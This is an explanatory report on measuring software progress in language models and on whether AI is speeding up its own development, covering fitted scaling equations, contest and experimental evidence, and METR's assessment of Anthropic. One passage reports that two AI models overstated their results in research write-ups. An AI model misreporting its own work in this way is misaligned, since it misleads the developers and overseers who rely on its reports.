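The estimated rate depends just as much on the level of performance chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated it at several levels of accuracy on image recognition. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold reduction per year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about a 250,000-fold reduction per year.

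### Fitting an equation

The other method uses every model in the data, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, turned to it after trying the first method, which gave between 1.7 and 4.1 times a year depending on which older model later ones had to match. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's loss on standard sets of text, and added the date to the Chinchilla law:

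L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Y is the publication date and Y₀ a base year. The coefficients a and b set how fast the two parts of the loss shrink each year when N and D are fixed. The formula omits the floor E because the data were too noisy to estimate it, and including it hardly changed the result.

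The rate follows from asking how much larger a base-year model would have to be to do equally well. Waiting one year multiplies the first term by e^(−a). Making the model e^(a/α) times as large has exactly the same effect, so better software makes N effectively grow at a rate of a/α a year. By the same reasoning, D effectively grows at b/β. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up:

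a/α + b/β = 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96

Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, a year. The published estimate, a median over many refits, is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, which is equivalent to growth of 2.7 times a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or growth of 6.3 to 1.8 times a year.

Almost all of this progress appears in the data term. That could mean better text or better use of the same text, and the equation does not separate these two effects. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to the parameter term, while the total stayed fairly stable.

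Loss on ordinary text says little about modern reasoning models, so Ho and colleagues (2025) replaced it with the ability scores that they had calculated from 38 benchmarks. Their equation is simpler:

C = k × ln F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is ability, F is training compute, k is the gain in ability when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and b measures the quality of a model's software. If b rises by Δb in a year, ln F can fall by Δb/k without reducing ability, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

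Training compute and software have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate in data on all models. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that shared a training recipe but differed in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, which implies software progress by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

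The estimates behind that average vary widely. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20 and gives a rate of 4, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and gives 20. A lower k means that added compute raises ability less, so better software must account for more of the improvement. The researchers were suspicious of Llama 3.1's low value and could not explain it, but they had no strong grounds for excluding it.

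Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. They compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to find γ, the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1%. In their model,

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of software)

where each growth rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly factor. Dividing the horizon's growth by γ and subtracting the growth of compute leaves software progress, at about 3.5 times a year.

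All these calculations estimate software progress as the progress that remains after accounting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Any mistake about compute therefore also distorts the estimate of software progress.

### Contests and experiments

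An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the method and keeping everything else the same. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, comes close to this. Contestants train a small language model, with at most 124 million active parameters, on a fixed collection of web text, and compete to reach a set loss fastest on eight H100s. Every record comes with its code and training curves, so anyone can see how much time each change saved.

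The contest started from a copy of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 design, and contestants have since cut the FLOP needed by a factor of about 30. Spread over 2019 to 2026, that is a factor of about 1.6 a year. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, while running the chips more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest.

Some winning tricks work only at this model size or on this particular target, which makes the contest's rate too high. The contest also understates overall software progress because it fixes the data and the model size, which leaves out gains from better text and from methods that suit larger models. Allowing for better data would raise the rate to about 2.2, but this adjustment depends on scattered information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

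Other experiments on small models give similar results. Patel and Han found a gain of 1.57 times a year from better data and better recipes combined. Gundlach and colleagues retrained models with older and newer methods, and their results implied a gain of about 1.6 times a year at 10¹⁸ FLOP and, by extrapolation, 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP.

A comparison of training costs gives a figure in the same range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while seven years later an open program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 6, which leaves a factor of about 100 for software, or a 1.9-fold improvement each year.

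### The estimates compared

The table includes a judgement by Anson Ho, who co-wrote two of the papers. He published it in an Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026 after reviewing the earlier estimates.

| Estimate | Data | Period | Times a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of 231 language models | 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Ability scores from 38 benchmarks | To 2025 | 6 | 2–50 (95%, across families) |
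| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, two model families | 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2–40 (95%) |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | About 80 models on a benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 (80%, around a best guess of 20) |
| Ho's judgement | All of the above, and post-training | Early 2026 | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retrained models, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.2 | Not given |
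| NanoGPT speedrun | One small model, fixed data | 2019–2026 | 1.6 | Not given |

The interval for the 2024 paper is also too narrow. With updated data it runs from 1.5 to 64.

Policy documents quote different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the original interval of the 2024 paper. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60 times a year. The catch-up figures are relevant to its argument, which concerns how soon someone with much less compute can reproduce a dangerous capability.

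*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates of software progress into a rate of 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the price of running open models, which fell by a factor of 3.2 a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates based on training. The weights are a matter of judgement, and one of the four estimates is only 1.09 times a year because it leaves out every gain that grows with compute.

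### Why the estimates disagree

*Developers differ in software quality.* The equation in the 2024 paper assumes that all models of the same date have equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates software progress. If good methods instead let a developer lead with less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates software progress.

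There is some evidence of the second problem. Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, but the 2024 paper's fit gives 0.04. Using 0.37 in the earlier calculation lowers b/β from 0.90 to 0.10, so the gain from the data term falls from 2.5 times a year to 1.1. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values could differ for other reasons. For example, most of the models in the 2024 paper were small, and at that scale a high exponent and a low one fit the data almost equally well.

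Whitfill also simulated the bias, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. With a true growth rate of 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume. Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating for the 2024 estimate.

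*Inefficient models can set the baseline.* Differences between developers distort the first method too. In MIRI's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. Software did not improve that much in a week. xAI had probably used more compute to make up for less efficient methods, but the calculation counts the gap between the two companies as progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute, which implies an even more absurd rate of software improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million, times a year.

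Missing data make this worse. OpenAI's o1 came before Grok 3, was about as capable, and plausibly used less compute, but it is not in MIRI's data because nobody outside OpenAI has a good estimate of its compute. Still, Grok 3 does not explain MIRI's whole result. Without it and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that used a great deal of compute, the average falls from 57 to 44 and the median stays at 16. The median is safer to use because a few extreme levels can't move it much.

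MIRI counts distilled models, which learned from stronger ones, while Ho and colleagues (2025) try to exclude them. Including them is right for estimating how quickly others can catch up, but it may greatly overstate progress at the frontier. Distilled models are hard to separate from the rest because developers often don't disclose distillation. Distillation may also affect the estimates less than one would expect, since Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included the distilled models.

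*Post-training.* The 2024 paper measures only how well models predict text, so it misses improvements from RL and longer reasoning. The later estimates include some of those improvements in the capability scores, but their compute figures cover mostly pre-training. This makes software progress look faster than it is. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year and measured training compute grows 5-fold, which leaves a factor of 3 for software. If training compute grows 7-fold once RL is counted, as in the earlier example, the factor for software is only 15/7, or about 2.1.

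Little is known about the rate of progress from post-training alone. Anthropic's safety policy mentions a rate of 3x a year, but calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning.

MIRI's index includes many tasks that require tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. Older models therefore look worse on it than they would on the tasks of their own time, which makes progress look faster.

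*Insiders and outsiders may count different gains as software progress.* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this may include gains that outsiders would attribute to hardware. If a developer adds chips, sees utilisation fall from 60% to 40%, and then restores it to 60%, its engineers may call that a 1.5-fold improvement in software. An outsider who assumes 60% utilisation when calculating training compute has already included that gain, so multiplying the insider's rate by the outsider's growth in compute would count it twice.

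These objections make it unreasonable to rely on any single figure, but they don't all shift the estimate in the same direction. Ho's central value of 10 times a year is higher than most formal estimates because it includes post-training, which has improved quickly since 2024. It would be hard to defend as a long-run average. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so that rate would imply that software became about a million times more efficient between them, although their designs are not very different. Better data could explain part of such a gain. Another part could come from a few older improvements that save more compute as training runs get larger, in which case the rate depends on the size of the run as well as the year.

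## Dividing a capability gain between compute and software

If training compute grows 5-fold and software improves 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and it makes no sense to ask how many of those 15 units came from compute. Logarithms get round this by turning the product into a sum:

compute's share = ln(growth of compute) / (ln(growth of compute) + ln(software progress))

In this example the share is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10), or 59%. Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows 5 times a year is fairly secure. The rate of software progress is not, and the answer depends on it:

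| Software progress, times a year | Compute's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 77% | 23% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% |
| 50 | 29% | 71% |

Published estimates cover this whole range, so a division of this kind mostly restates whichever rate its author chose.

Most estimates of software progress are what remains after accounting for compute, so an error in compute growth also causes an opposite error in software progress. In the earlier example, counting reinforcement learning (RL) raised the growth of compute from 5-fold to 7-fold and cut software progress from 3-fold to 2.1-fold. This raises compute's share of the capability gain from 59% to 72%.

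Ho and colleagues (2024) made the same calculation for 2014 to 2023. They compared a 22,000-fold gain from software with roughly million-fold growth in compute, and attributed 58% of the combined gain to compute. They warned that the software figure is an extrapolation, since no models in their data show a gain even half as large.

### Two statistical divisions

Ho and colleagues also took particular pairs of models and divided the improvement from one to the other among the factors behind it. Their equation is not a simple sum, so each factor's share depends on which one they consider first.

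The split between compute and software can depend on which is counted first. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100, meaning that its uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 100 equally likely ones. More compute alone would lower this to 40, better software alone to 60, and both together to 24. If compute is counted first, it gets credit for 60 points and software for the remaining 16. If software is counted first, it gets 40 and compute gets 36. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's credit over all possible orders. Here it gives compute 48 points and software 28, or 63% and 37% of the gain.

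Ho and colleagues used four factors: model size, the amount of training text, how efficiently the model uses its size, and how efficiently it uses the text. The table adds the first two as compute and the last two as software. The table includes three network designs. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an improved recurrent network. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares tokens directly through attention, and nearly all current language models use it.

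| From | To | Compute and data | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 95% | 5% |

The published range of 60–95% for the share of gains due to compute and data is the spread across such pairs, not a margin of error. Software's share is only 5% in the last row partly because software had about a year to improve, while developers were increasing compute very quickly. The method divides up the predictions of a fitted equation, so any mistake in that equation, including the selection bias that Whitfill described, also affects the estimated shares.

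Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of that score, which is zero at 50%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect is the part of the log-odds shared by models released around the same time, and the developer effect is the part shared by one company's models. Dividing either effect by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The period effect rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods, so shared software progress was equivalent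 to 0.69 / 0.79 = 0.87 orders of magnitude of compute, or a factor of about 7.5.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and the period about 7%, while the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. The 32% measures how well differences in compute predict differences in score in this sample, rather than how much compute affects scores. If all the models had used the same compute, compute would explain none of the variation, even if it had a large effect on scores.

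The better-known figure, that compute explains 80–90% at the frontier, comes from adding up the regression's terms for a single top model. Compute's share of the total is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of each model's predicted level, so they don't say what share of the improvement between the two came from compute. Mertens and colleagues give that separately:

| Source of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
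|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared software progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole gain because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would predict. That shortfall may come from an error in the compute figure. The regression uses 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about 16 times the middle of the range that Epoch AI derived from OpenAI's clusters. With Epoch AI's figure and the same coefficients, compute would contribute about 2.0 instead of 2.9, and most of the unexplained shortfall would disappear. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from the same kind of outside estimate, and compute was still the largest factor at the frontier.

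The slope of 0.79 is another weak point, because most of the 809 models used to estimate it are much smaller than GPT-4.5. Among the larger models of the major developers, the slope is only 0.47 and the period effect is 0.80, which would raise the estimated contribution of shared software progress from a factor of 7.5 to about 50. This estimate is rough because it is based on 61 models, but it suggests that the main regression may overstate compute's contribution at the frontier.

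Below the frontier, software matters more however the results are interpreted. The smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% needed 10^23.1 FLOP of training compute early in the period and 10^21.4 later, a 50-fold reduction. In the regression, shared progress and the developers' own methods account for about equal shares of this reduction. The later model, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, has 4 billion parameters, so 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train it on only about 100 billion tokens. It probably learned a good deal from a larger model, whose training compute isn't included in the 10^21.4 figure.

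The study leaves out reasoning models because their inference compute is unknown. Adding the ten that were available lowered the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, but compute remained the largest contributor.

Neither study shows what would have happened if developers had used more compute and changed nothing else. Whitfill's objection applies to both, because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small trials.

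### When the value of software depends on compute

Every method so far has assumed that better software multiplies compute by the same factor at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) proposed testing this for each improvement by comparing old and new methods at two levels of compute. An improvement is compute-independent if the gain is similar at both levels, and compute-dependent if the gain is small at the lower level and large at the higher one.

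Gundlach and colleagues did this for whole network designs. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers without four later improvements, all on the same web text, split into tokens the same way. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia V100 chips.

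The modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. (A revision in November 2026 raises the first figure to 7.9.) The fitted curves show why the advantage grows. For each design,

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, 1.9 is the floor, and α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that an LSTM would need to match a Transformer. The ratio between them grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The retro Transformer's α is 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one's, so the later improvements shifted the curve but hardly changed its slope.

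In the first version of the paper, extending the curves to around 10²³ FLOP gives a total software gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. Switching to the Transformer contributes a factor of 846, and dividing compute between model size and data by the Chinchilla rule instead of Kaplan's contributes a factor of nearly 10. These two changes account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.5. The paper treats 10²³ FLOP as the frontier of 2025, based on a long-run trend in notable AI models, but the largest training runs that year used thousands of times as much compute.

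Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) points out that the same improvements would have been worth only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With these two figures, one can calculate how the credit for going from an LSTM at 10¹⁸ FLOP to a modern model at 10²³ depends on the order:

| Order | Gain from compute | Gain from software | Compute's share |
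|---|---|---|---|
| More compute first, then new software | 100,000-fold | 21,400-fold | 54% |
| New software first, then more compute | 13.8 million-fold | 155-fold | 77% |

Both rows describe the same progress and reach the same total, but they differ in whether they credit a factor of 138 to compute or to software. This factor appeared only because developers had both the Transformer and the compute to exploit it. A Shapley calculation would split it evenly, giving compute 65% of the total. That is a reasonable convention, but no measurement could show that the split is correct.

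The choice of reference model causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large modern models that all use the same methods. Because the methods don't change, the models' efficiency doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, but it appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM of equal performance.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The Transformer runs went up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷, so applying the result at 10²³ means extending the LSTM's curve by six orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes have large effects over that distance. The revised paper gives a total gain of 3,360-fold at the compute it assumes for 2023, about half the first version's figure for that year. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller, the total would fall to 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the total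 would rise to 35,860-fold, even with both curves held at their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two largest changes still account for most of the gain throughout that range.

LSTMs might also do better with more tuning at each size, which would shrink the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers have a greater advantage on long texts. Forethought also notes that the paper treats the saving from mixture-of-experts designs as constant, although later studies found that it grows with compute, so scale-dependence may matter more than the paper suggests.

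Historical data cannot settle the matter. Ho and colleagues (2024) tried equations whose slopes change over time, and these fitted about as well as the one they chose. They estimated the Transformer's advantage at only 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, but they assumed that switching to a Transformer lowers the reducible part of the loss by the same percentage at every scale. That assumption largely rules out the effect that Gundlach and colleagues found.

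The slopes differed within the measured range, and the same changes mattered most in two versions of the analysis. This is good evidence that some software gains depend on scale. The figure of 20,000 is much less certain, and it compares modern models with an enormous LSTM that nobody would have built.

### Whether better data did most of the work

Beren instead explains fast software progress mostly by changes in training data. Qwen3, from 2025, performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Beren attributes most of the difference to text that developers selected or wrote to teach the abilities that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and might still do better on a test of obscure forum posts, though nobody runs such a test. Beren presents this explanation as a judgement from experience, not a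 measurement. Beren makes an exception for RL, considering it a real advance in method even though it also depends on data.

Data can matter at scales well above those of most experiments. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²² FLOP each. Average scores on ten tasks were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2 with three web datasets. This spread of 7 points was larger than the gain from the architecture change tested in the paper. However, all three datasets were fairly recent, so the runs don't show how much data improved over the years.

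The experiment by Patel and Han comes closer to a test over time. They found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from training recipes, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. A statistical model that added a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the benefit of better data depended little on the recipe.

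This result conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' less than it seems to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2's, which already uses a Transformer, and they chose the best balance of model size and data for every combination. Their design therefore excludes the gains from adopting the Transformer and from improving that balance, the two changes Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Gundlach and colleagues trained everything on one dataset, so they could not have found a gain from better data.

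The two studies also measure performance differently. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on how well models predict fixed collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text, which practice on exam-style questions would barely improve. Better data could explain much more of the gain in estimates based on benchmarks. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, concludes that data and scale-dependence both matter but that neither fully explains the numbers. Ho adds that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

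The benefits of data may depend on scale. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that filtering helps at low compute but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If so, estimates of filtering's contribution from small experiments are too high for frontier models. The argument is only about filtering, so it provides little evidence about text that developers write for a purpose.

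### An experiment that could decide

Beren proposes training an architecture from 2022 and one from 2025 on data from each of those years, with compute fixed. To test scale-dependence as well, researchers would have to repeat this at several levels of compute and include the LSTM. For example, they could train an LSTM, an early Transformer and a modern Transformer on both an old dataset and a new one, at each power of ten from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Because the researchers would set the compute themselves, they would avoid the selection problem that Whitfill describes.

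The explanations predict different results. If Gundlach and colleagues' slopes hold, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM should grow about 35-fold between the smallest and largest budgets. If data produced most of the improvement since the Transformer arrived, changing the dataset should save more compute than switching from the early Transformer to the modern one, even at 10²² FLOP. The case against filtering would gain support if the saving from changing the dataset shrank as compute grew.

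The old dataset would have to be large enough that the biggest models didn't repeat it many times. Otherwise, researchers couldn't separate the effect of better text from the effect of more text. The Pile, which Beren suggests, is a better choice than the much smaller OpenWebText. Researchers would also need to measure loss on neutral text and scores on a wide range of tasks, including some that developers don't prepare data for.

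At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000, and all 30 runs would cost a little under $100,000. Tuning and repeat runs would multiply that, and LSTMs would run less efficiently because they have to process tokens in sequence. The total would still be small for a frontier developer, and some developers may already have much of the answer from internal experiments.

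Such an experiment would cover only pre-training. Forethought expects the efficiency gain from RL to depend on scale too, since a model that almost never succeeds at a task has few successes to learn from, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Many of the models in this experiment would be too weak to learn much from RL on difficult tasks, so measuring RL's contribution would require larger models and a much larger budget.

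## Judging how much AI speeds up its own development

AI systems now write training code, run experiments and look for better methods, which is the work that produces software progress. If they are speeding that work up, estimates of future progress based on past rates will be too low. The evidence for a speedup ranges from counts of AI-written code to faster growth in capability. The counts are easy to collect but only loosely related to progress, and faster growth can have causes other than AI.

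### Code, surveys and measured output

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, and that the typical engineer there merges 8 times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

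Even a true eightfold gain in coding speed would make research as a whole much less than eight times as fast. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week on code and the rest on choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding 8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a week's work takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 weeks, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. The gain could be larger if faster coding makes new kinds of experiment worthwhile, or smaller if checking the code takes a lot of time.

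Surveys ask staff to judge the overall effect, but people can mean very different things by the same number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up strictly, to mean that the company would do equally well without any AI assistance if its technical staff did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Someone who answers "four times" may mean only that the tasks they give to AI get done four times as fast.

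METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Experiments can measure how long work takes with and without AI instead of relying on opinions. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower between February and June 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a follow-up study of newer tools. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay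 from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and the time records are unreliable for people who run several agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the gain over an older model rather than over working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear measure of success, while much of a researcher's job is deciding which tasks are worth doing.

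### Research tasks done by agents

Some tests have an agent do the whole task without a human. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the speed-up rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Real training runs don't have that much room for improvement, because a run that already uses 20–40% of its chips' peak speed could become at most 2.5 to 5 times as fast through better use of the same chips.

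Agents can also complete longer tasks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. But post-training a model with known methods is easier than inventing better ones.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a developer that counted promising reports from its agents would overestimate their progress. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

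The AI company Prime Intellect saw something similar when it let agents do research without internet access. The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resembled ones already in the literature.

Such failures show that these models could not replace the researchers who invent methods. AI may still speed up research, because a person with a good idea can use agents to test it sooner. To find out whether this leads to faster progress, one has to look at capability itself.

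### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to judge how much AI speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

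METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers should not assume that it would settle the matter.

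The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
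| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, so it made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in nearly two. The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score.

METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, in which case the Anthropic-only figure would better reflect real ability. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and 1.4 would mean less than half as much acceleration as 1.9.

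Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the newest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out the argument, which one could make from public models alone, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate had not otherwise changed. The internal models do make a change in slope more likely, but a year is still a short time to tell a faster rate from one or two unusually good models.

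Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was technically consistent with the private estimate but gave readers the impression that the estimate was lower.

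### How much of the acceleration AI causes

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but describes this estimate as substantially uncertain. Lorica reports that the researchers are sure a faster rise in training compute was not the cause. They think other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can only check whether it is consistent with other evidence.

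Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and on a simple reading AI contributes 0.72 of that. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate. This comparison leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers would have to work to produce such a result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Effective compute grows through both training compute and software. If training compute keeps its old pace, all the extra progress must come from software, which has to speed up by more than the total. With s as software's share of the original growth, doubling the total requires

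speed-up of software progress = (1 + s) / s

The required speed-up is 3 times if software's share was half, and 2.5 times if it was two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times because the total acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Software progress depends on R&D compute as well as researchers' labour, because researchers need compute to test ideas. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so progress grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Making software progress 2–3 times as fast would then require researchers to work 4–9 times as fast. Sustaining the faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that researchers would now need to work about 10 times as fast.

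Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weak support because such self-reports are unreliable and Cotra's figure would change considerably with slightly different assumptions. The most important of these is that R&D compute has not grown faster than before.

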